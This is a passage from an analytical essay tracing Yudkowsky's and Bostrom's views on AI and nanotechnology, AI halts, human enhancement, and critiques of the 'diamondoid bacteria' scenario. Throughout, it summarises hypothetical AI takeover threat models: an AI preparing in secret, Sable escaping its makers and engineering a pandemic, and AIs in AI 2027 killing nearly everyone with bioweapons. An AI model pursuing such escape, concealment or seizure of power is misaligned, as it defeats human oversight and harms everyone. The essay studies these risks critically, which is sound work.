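He had what looked like a proof that the sensible thing was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, whether or not some outcomes really are better than others. If some are, a superintelligence will discover which ones and bring them about. If none are, a world in which an AI kills everybody is no worse than this one.

The proof fails in both cases. A mind can know what is right without caring about it, a possibility that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis later made central to the subject. And people may value their lives and their children's lives whether or not the universe contains a standard that requires it. Yudkowsky also argued that a reasoner needs no initial goals, because it can start by assuming only that one choice is better than another. But a chess program built with only the information that some moves are better than others, and not what counts as winning,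 has no basis for preferring any move.

### The plan's author against the plan

Yudkowsky began to abandon the premise in 2000. After starting the Singularity Institute, he thought it prudent to have a plan in case an AI did not find the right goals by itself. For that he had to ask in technical detail how to give an AI a morality, and the problem looked harder the more he studied it. By 2001 he had written a book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI*, on how designers could make an AI benevolent and keep it that way while it rewrote itself.

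But he didn't slow down. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a forecast from this period that the project's final AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The target date had hardly changed, although the work now included a problem that nobody knew how to solve.

Yudkowsky (2008) described his past mistakes in a series of September posts, including "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He had grown up believing that technology was good and that people who feared it were foolish. He first had doubts in about 1997, when other enthusiasts assured him that nanotechnology would be easy to manage and he could see that their arguments were bad. He came to fear nanotechnology but still trusted artificial intelligence, which he saw as the solution to the danger.

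In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September, Yudkowsky asks why he didn't say "Stop" in 2001, when he already knew that an AI would need the right goals. He answers that he hadn't realised "on a gut level" that nature was allowed to kill him. He always wore a seat belt because he understood that one person could die, but he had thought the future was indestructible.

A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* identified the flaw in the old plan more directly. The reader told Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, that outpacing other risks matters only if your own project leads to a better outcome.

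### Bostrom's case for an order

Bostrom reached a conclusion similar to the young Yudkowsky's about which technology should come first, but without assuming that a superintelligence would be good. In "Existential Risks" (2002), he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence among the main threats to humanity. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast different technologies developed, and so perhaps their order. Under what he called differential technological development, people would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. In biotechnology, for example, researchers should develop vaccines and sensors before others develop new germ weapons.

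Superintelligence was a special case because it was both dangerous and protective. Bostrom thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. If it came early, it could help build defences against nanotechnology and shorten the period in which people had dangerous replicators but no protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making uploading possible. Kurzweil made similar arguments, and Ben Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity while people developed dangerous technologies.

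An example shows when this argument works. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity, and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance if people face it alone but only a 1 per cent chance if a friendly superintelligence helps.

| Order | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, then AI | 90% | 80% | 28% |
| AI, then nanotechnology | 80% | 99% | 21% |
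| Hurried AI, then nanotechnology | 70% | 99% | 31% |

If neither technology affected the other, the order would make no difference, because 0.9 times 0.8 is the same as 0.8 times 0.9. AI should come first in this example only because it makes nanotechnology safer. In the last row, people have made AI more dangerous by hurrying to get it first, and they end up worse off than if nanotechnology had come first. With these numbers, hurrying helps only if it raises the risk from AI by less than about 7 percentage points.

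In 1999 Yudkowsky in effect put the risk from AI at zero, since he was prepared to accept whatever a superintelligence did, and the risk from nanotechnology at close to 100 per cent. On those figures, any delay to AI would be a disaster. When he stopped believing that intelligence leads to good goals, AI became the largest risk in the calculation. There was also less reason to hurry AI development as the years passed and nobody built an assembler.

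In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still preferred AI to come before nanotechnology but gave more weight to reaching superintelligence late and well prepared. He distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as that from asteroid strikes or a nuclear stand-off, lasts as long as the situation does, so the total risk grows with time. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and people can reduce it by preparing.

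Suppose that the present state of the world carries a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year, and that twenty years of preparation would cut the risk of the step to superintelligence from 20 to 10 per cent. Waiting then brings the total to

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \times 0.9 \approx 18.6\%$$

which is slightly better than taking the step at once. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the total rises to 26 per cent and it is better not to wait. The young Yudkowsky's argument belongs to the second kind of case, with nanotechnological war as an enormous state risk about to begin.

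Such arguments are hard to act on. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, still listed as open questions which kinds of differential development to encourage and how. One difficulty is that protective research can have other uses. Partly for safety reasons, OpenAI's researchers developed methods of training language models on people's preferences, and those methods then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

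In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a further difficulty with developing AI first. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, so destructive weapons, new ways to seize power and disputes over the rights of digital minds might all arrive within a few years. People could leave some of these problems to a superintelligence they trusted. Others would arise before it existed, such as a weapon built with the help of earlier AI, or would require early decisions that nobody could reverse later.

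### Stop AI and enhance people first

Yudkowsky has since changed his preferred order, and now wants human enhancement to come before AI. In a chapter on AI and global risk, also from 2008, he classified plans by how many people must cooperate. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, because one group can do it. Slowing down a bad one requires most people to agree, and giving it up requires everyone to agree, which he called impossible. At the time he still favored a local strategy, in which a small team would solve the problem of goals and build the first superintelligence.

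By 2022 he thought the small team had failed. He wrote that nobody had a workable plan for alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In a magazine article in March 2023 he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest models. Getting from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers would also have to get it right the first time, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

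A halt only gains time, and someone must still use it to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), came to think that people of present ability should not attempt this at all. They would first make people more intelligent, by genetic methods or even uploading, and leave the problem to them. They put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Most of the book argues that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to monitor powerful AI chips and prevent anyone from building it. They consider human enhancement the most hopeful way out.

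Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has worked out the details more fully than anyone else. In a 2024 survey he compared ways to produce people far cleverer than almost anyone alive today, including brain implants, direct links between brains and gene editing in adults. He judged that changing the genomes of future children was most likely to work, and he later founded an organisation in Berkeley to promote the research. Choosing among ten embryos would add only a few IQ points with the genetic scores that researchers have tested, which is far too little for his purpose. His plan therefore depends on methods such as iterated selection or large-scale editing, which nobody can yet use safely.

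More intelligent researchers would presumably speed up work on dangerous AI as well as on alignment. Bostrom considered this in 2014 and still thought that enhancing human intelligence would help on balance. Engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but they can't safely learn to control a superintelligence that way. That work depends more on foresight, which he expected greater intelligence to improve most. The argument is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and some very clever people who have worked on alignment for twenty years still disagree about what the problem is.

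The value of the plan depends mostly on how dangerous AI would be without it. If someone puts the risk at 90 per cent, thinks enhanced researchers could cut it to 30, and gives a halt a one in five chance of lasting long enough, the plan lowers the risk from 90 to 78 per cent, which is worth a great deal of trouble. If someone starts from 10 per cent and expects enhancement to halve it, the plan with the same chance of success lowers the risk by only one percentage point, and it requires giving up decades of advanced AI.

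Bostrom argued in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence that such a delay would itself lead to deaths. He considered only the interests of people alive now, and compared superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since it might cure ageing. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.5 billion would die during a 25-year halt. He found that, for many levels of risk, it would be best to develop the capability quickly and pause only briefly before using it fully. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose existence had been his main reason for worrying about extinction in 2002.

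The old Extropians still disagree about this. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate about the future of AI among Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all active on the mailing list in the late 1990s. In 1999 More had said on the list that he would rather become something better than be replaced by it. Yudkowsky has moved much closer to that position, while More has argued against pausing AI.

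### Too slow a second time

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky ruled out enhancing children because they would not start to contribute until 2030. No one began, so the wait is now longer. Even if a clinic could produce a greatly enhanced child in 2030, which is very optimistic, that child would not turn 25 until 2055. Yudkowsky has since answered the objection by proposing to stop AI development, which he had mocked den Otter for suggesting.

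Enforcing a halt may be easier than he thought in 1999, when he expected that people could hide an AI on home computers. Training the most advanced models has turned out to require thousands of specialised chips, made by a few companies and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find these buildings much more easily than they can find drugs. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4.

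But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would fit under the limit in less than three years, and over 25 years the computing required would shrink almost a trillionfold. Progress would probably slow long before that, especially if few people could train large models, but the authorities couldn't rely on it. The draft therefore also restricts research into algorithms, though inspectors would find this harder to monitor than chips, which they can count.

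### Whose children and whose goals

Den Otter also raised an objection about values that now applies to Yudkowsky's own proposal. When Yudkowsky predicted that enhanced people would be his friends and help him, den Otter asked whether an ordinary person with an upgraded brain would share his goals. Yudkowsky had already told him that he would trust an AI more than an uploaded human, and more than himself. Yudkowsky now holds the opposite view, with good reason. An enhanced child would still have a human brain, human parents and a human childhood, and would probably care about other people for the same reasons most of us do.

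That makes cruelty to all of humanity unlikely, but it is no reason to expect caution. In 1999 Yudkowsky was a very intelligent young man with good intentions, and he was trying to build a superintelligence as fast as he could because of a mistaken argument about morality. People more able than him might make fewer such mistakes, or they might defend them better. The companies building AI would also offer them a lot of money.

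Inequality is a problem for any plan that begins with expensive clinics. If only rich families or a few countries could have enhanced children, others would have reason to fear being left behind and might turn to AI to catch up, which would make the halt on AI harder to maintain. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and widely available, and thinks the state should leave parents free to choose their children's genomes.

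That freedom makes the plan less reliable as a safeguard. Parents already weigh predicted IQ against health and other traits, and many would hesitate to have a child far outside the normal range. Such a child might also choose a career in music instead of mathematics. A government could try to produce alignment researchers directly, but it would be choosing children's genes for a public purpose, which is much closer to the old eugenics than anything the clinics sell.

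## Nanotechnology as something a superintelligence would build

When Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, he feared that people would build assemblers before they built an AI. A few years later, his main fear was that an AI would build the assemblers itself. Yudkowsky (2008) described this scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. Drexler had expected assemblers to supply the computers for a superhuman mind. In Yudkowsky's chapter, the mind already runs on ordinary computers and designs molecular machines so that it can act on the world without human help. He still worried that somebody would use nanocomputers to create an AI by brute force.

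### A civilisation in a box

Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to take comfort from the fact that a mind in a computer, however fast it thinks, can act only as fast as the people and machines that carry out its instructions. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation shut in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms.

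Yudkowsky thought that if an AI built faster arms to act on the world, they would probably be molecular. Drexler calculated that a molecular arm could make more than a million movements a second, and atoms are precise, ready-made parts available everywhere. Yudkowsky used the term "rapid infrastructure" for any means of acting quickly on a large scale, and accepted that there might be means other than molecular ones.

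He sketched one possible route. The AI would design proteins that assemble themselves into a simple machine, and get people in ordinary laboratories to make them. That machine would build a better one, and so on up to full molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that this might take about a week, which would give a mind as fast as Vinge's prisoner the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan. He admitted that he didn't know the shortest route, and warned that every detail added to a story makes it less probable.

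The week is realistic only if the AI can solve the design problem almost entirely by thinking, because a week leaves time for just one or two rounds of laboratory work. Existing laboratories also have to be good enough to make the first machine.

### From an illustration to a lower bound

Bostrom reproduced the scenario in *Superintelligence* as an illustration and made it part of a longer sequence, in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. He wrote that if its weapons could copy themselves, the first stockpile could be microscopic. But he also listed other abilities the AI might use that don't depend on new chemistry, including strategy, hacking, persuasion and making money.

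In June 2022 Yudkowsky put the scenario second in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He described nanotechnology as his usual "concrete example" and as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and perhaps something worse that nobody has thought of. In this version, machines he called "diamondoid bacteria" spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and kill everybody at the same moment.

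Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology in other items on the list. He treats the ability to build it as one sign that an AI is so dangerous that nobody would survive a mistake. He argues that a friendly AI would need roughly this much power to stop other people from building an unfriendly one. He also argues that nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology by trial and error, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. The AI would have to learn on safer problems and then apply that learning to a very different one, and its good behaviour might not carry over.

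Yudkowsky and Soares put less emphasis on nanotechnology in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and the online *Resources for Chapter 6* discuss several technologies that it might realistically develop. The book also tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it. Sable begins with money, stolen computing power and human helpers. It then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and robots take over much of the work. Sable develops advanced molecular machines only near the end, when it already has most of the power it needs.

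### Proteins by calculation

A protein's folded shape largely determines what it does. Sceptics used to tell Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold without supercomputers the size of planets. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict many structures about as accurately as laboratories measure them. AlphaFold 2 takes seconds to predict a structure, whereas John Kendrew's team took more than twenty years to produce the first three-dimensional model of a protein, in 1958 (Harvard Medicine, 2024).

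Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 in *AGI Ruin* as vindication, and he was right about this objection. Russ Altman, a bioengineer at Stanford University, was a little more careful in the Stanford HAI interview *AI has sped biological discovery cracking mystery proteins*. He said that mathematicians call a problem solved when the method works every time, but AlphaFold works most of the time, and someone then has to check whether the result looks usable.

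The scenario needs the reverse process, starting with a job and looking for a protein that will do it. This has improved quickly too. A common test is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had to test many thousands of designs for each target, and fewer than one in a hundred worked. In 2023 the same laboratory reported a 19 per cent success rate with its program RFdiffusion. BindCraft, a method that researchers in Switzerland and the United States published in 2025, averaged 46 per cent. The teams used different targets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the trend is clearly upward.

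Enzymes are harder to design because they have to drive a reaction as well as fit a molecule. In 2025 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a standard test reaction without screening huge numbers of variants in the laboratory. These enzymes were about a hundred times as efficient as earlier computer designs. In *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design*, Baker's Institute for Protein Design still lists materials for electronics and enzymes that clean up pollutants as goals for its next models.

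These results support the claim that thought can replace a lot of laboratory work, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, rather than working out its answers from the laws of physics. Nobody has a similar archive for machines made of diamond. The Ottawa team that placed carbon atoms mechanically in 2026 has published several hundred attempts, covering a handful of tools and reactions. Yudkowsky reasonably argues that a superintelligence would learn more than people do from the same evidence, but it could not learn about diamond surfaces from measurements that nobody had made.

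An AI without data could try to calculate the chemistry from first principles. The cost of the standard high-accuracy method rises with the seventh power of the size of the molecule. Doubling the molecule therefore takes 128 times as much computing, and a million times as much computing allows a molecule only

$$\left(10^6\right)^{1/7} \approx 7.2$$

times as large. Cheaper methods can handle many more atoms but make larger errors, and the Ottawa team's calculated bond strengths did not reliably show which bond would break.

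In a long online discussion of these limits, one reader replied that protein folding is also intractable in the worst case, but AlphaFold succeeded by finding a good approximation. Nobody can rule out a similar shortcut for diamond. Another reader thought the argument was circular, because an AI might need nanocomputers to calculate how to build nanocomputers. Drexler's loop has the same gap, although an AI that controlled a large share of the world's existing chips would start with far more computing power than he had in mind.

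### Counting the failures

Even a 46 per cent success rate leaves a designer with many failures. Suppose that a simple machine has ten different protein parts and that each design works with a probability of 0.46, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work on the first attempt is

$$0.46^{10} \approx 0.0004$$

or about one in 2,400. The designer can improve the odds by making ten versions of every part. The chance that at least one version of each part works is then about 98 per cent, but somebody has to test a hundred proteins to find out which ones those are. The parts also have to work together, and a protein that sticks to its target has passed a much easier test than a part in a machine.

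A superintelligence would presumably have a higher success rate than today's programs. If the design for each part worked 99 times in 100, a ten-part machine would work on the first attempt about nine times in ten, but a machine with a thousand different parts almost never would. Testing in stages solves this problem, as it does for human engineers, but each stage takes time in a laboratory. The one-week timeline in Yudkowsky's sketch therefore depends on near-perfect designs, a very simple machine or both.

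Recent work with automated laboratories supports a weaker version of the premise. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. The AI needed little human help, but the work took more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and improved a process that biologists already understood well.

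### Ten months with a diamond

The most detailed criticism of the scenario is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 review by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a message Yudkowsky posted in 2021 and examines progress towards building such things.

The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led. It aimed to develop a factory, possibly small enough to sit on a desk, that would make diamond products from simple ingredients such as natural gas. According to titotal, the group planned to have commercial nanofactories working by 2030. Almost everyone in the group did theory. One of their papers simulated a tool that puts a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pulls away. The version with germanium atoms failed four times out of five. In a later simulation by the group, it succeeded every time,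 which titotal found hard to believe. The first paper also found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbour.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic, led the group's only experimental team. The team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Part of the trouble was the microscope's tip. Researchers working on silicon can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which went much better.

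Moriarty's difficulty counts against the idea that a designer could foresee everything by thinking. The calculations about the carbon tool might have been correct, but nobody learned from them that the microscope would keep losing its tip. A superintelligence would foresee more such problems than people do, and it could read about Moriarty's, but it would still run into others with equipment that nobody had used for the purpose before.

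At the 2023 rate of research, titotal guessed, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years, if it came at all. Moriarty told him that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. The review treats placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard, but the Ottawa team has since surprised them both by placing many, though on silicon instead of diamond.

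Several readers pointed out a more serious limitation of the estimate. Titotal assumed no intelligence explosion in the near future, while Yudkowsky's scenario begins after one. If AI compressed a century of progress into a few years, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues it could, and nanotechnology kept pace, titotal's 60 years would also shrink to a few years. Slow experiments might stretch that to a decade or two. Any of these timelines would be alarming, but all are much longer than a week.

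The premise about existing laboratories is strongest for the first step, since commercial laboratories already make proteins to order. Getting from proteins to diamond is harder, because protein machines work in warm water and the only tools that have placed carbon this way work in a cold vacuum. Titotal asked why a wobbly protein arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and how it would stop the tools from sticking to each other, but nobody has published a good answer.

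*Grey goo is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds physical reasons to doubt that tiny replicators could outdo living cells in the open. Heat spreads so quickly over short distances that a machine the size of a cell couldn't melt material in one place and stay cool in another, as a 3D printer does. Replicators made largely of a rare element would soon run out of it, and a shortage of iron already limits the growth of many algae and bacteria. These objections apply to swarms that live on whatever they find, but matter much less for molecular machines in a factory, which an AI could supply with pure materials and power.

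### Drexler without the agent

In his online essays, Drexler now objects to a different part of the scenario, the habit of talking about "the AI" as a single being with drives of its own. He argues that people expect any intelligent system to care about its own survival because every intelligence they have known evolved, and creatures that did not try to survive left no descendants. Engineers, he says, can build AI systems that have no such aim.

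If Drexler is right, the separate AI services he described in 2019 could develop molecular manufacturing without any of them wanting to use it. The people who directed the work would gain the power, and the danger would come mainly from them and their rivals, as Drexler had worried in 1986.

Drexler's view is a good description of something people could choose to do, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because many customers want an agent that will take a goal and pursue it with little supervision, and companies already sell such agents. Drexler has said much less about what happens when people use them. His view also doesn't make the chemistry any easier, since a group of systems without drives would need the same experiments as a single system with them.

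### Is nanotechnology only an example?

Yudkowsky's defenders often reply that his case does not depend on nanotechnology. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a restatement of his list, opens with the power of general intelligence instead. Some sympathetic readers had long wanted a different example. *For FAI*, an early LessWrong post, complained that writers there kept mentioning molecular nanotechnology while glossing over the physics, which "sets off every crackpot alarm I have".

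The reply is partly right. People who play chess against a much stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and a superintelligence might likewise win in a way nobody has imagined. But even the best chess program can't win with only a king. An AI begins without hands, factories or legal authority, so anyone who argues that it would win has to show that it starts with enough resources to do so. The nanotechnology scenario was supposed to show that a little contact with the outside world would be enough. Without that scenario, the claim needs other support.

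Readers of titotal's review argued about how much the failure of the nanobot scenario should matter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader imagined a woman who says that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader argued that she may be right, but her listeners should be a little less worried than before. Another reader answered that the original prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only one way a saboteur might sink the ship.

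Suppose that an AI has ten possible ways to take over, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Removing nanotechnology leaves nine, and the probability falls only to 87 per cent. But the failure of one route may also be evidence about the rest. If people conclude that acting on the physical world is generally harder than they had thought, and cut each remaining chance to 10 per cent, the probability falls to 61 per cent. Refuting nanotechnology therefore helps Yudkowsky's critics much more if the reason it fails, that engineering requires slow experiments, also applies to other technologies.

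The argument may also become impossible to test if its supporters offer a new mechanism whenever an old one looks doubtful. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for a video about the 2025 book, lists a critique by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in 2008, when he treated unlimited power as a cautious engineering assumption, much as a civil engineer designs a bridge to carry more than it ever will. He wrote that an AI that would hurt people if it had magical powers has a flaw, whether or not it ever gets them. This is sensible advice for designing an AI, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

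The reader who came closest to settling the matter wrote that nanotechnology supports the version of the story in which an AI kills everyone without warning or visible preparation. An AI that can grow its own factories from common materials can do without people almost at once. An AI without this ability would still need people to run the power stations, mines and chip plants. It might be able to kill a great many people, for instance with a disease, but its computers would soon stop if nobody was left to repair the grid.

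Removing nanotechnology from the argument also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that humanity will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe. If an AI needs years of cooperation from people, some AIs will probably try to take over too early and fail. People can learn from those failures, though companies might misread or hide them. Yudkowsky's hope of rescue is weaker too, because a friendly AI without nanotechnology would find it harder to stop every other AI project quickly. The arguments about machines' goals are unaffected because they don't depend on what the machines can build.

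### Robots and ordinary factories

Recent scenarios describe an AI that gains physical power by slower and more familiar means. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the AIs first become indispensable to governments and companies. People build factories and robots for them in special economic zones, because the factories make money and China is doing the same. The AIs therefore never have to escape or hide a factory. In one of the two endings, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, once robots can keep the economy going.

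*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers through phones or headsets. Next, robots do all the work in factories, including making more robots. Nanotechnology, which was Drexler's starting point, comes last, as a possible way to speed up growth further in an economy that machines already run.

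The replicator in Drexler's bottle would multiply far faster than robots are likely to, completing twelve doublings in three hours and twenty minutes. If the world had a million robots able to do any human job, far more than exist now, and their number doubled every year, twelve doublings would take twelve years, or less if later doublings were quicker. There would then be about four billion robots, slightly more than the number of people who now work.

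Twelve years would give people time to notice and change their minds, if they still wanted to and could. Moravec's argument about robot competition and Kaczynski's about dependence both suggest they might not, because every new factory would make most people richer for a while. A government that closed its robot factories would also have to trust its rivals to close theirs.

An AI may not need many robots at first. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pointed out that AI systems could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that many people already work for someone they have never met. An AI could use such people to do physical work, but they could ask questions, go on strike or call the police.

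The robot scenarios also have uncertain premises. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in places that engineers have arranged around them. A robot economy would also have to make its own chips, so Hanson's old objection to self-sufficient factories applies here too, although an AI that ran the whole world economy would not have to fit its factory into a box. Still, compared with diamond machines, these are problems that engineers already know how to work on. Companies are selling general-purpose robots and spending billions of dollars to improve them, so anyone can see how fast they are improving.
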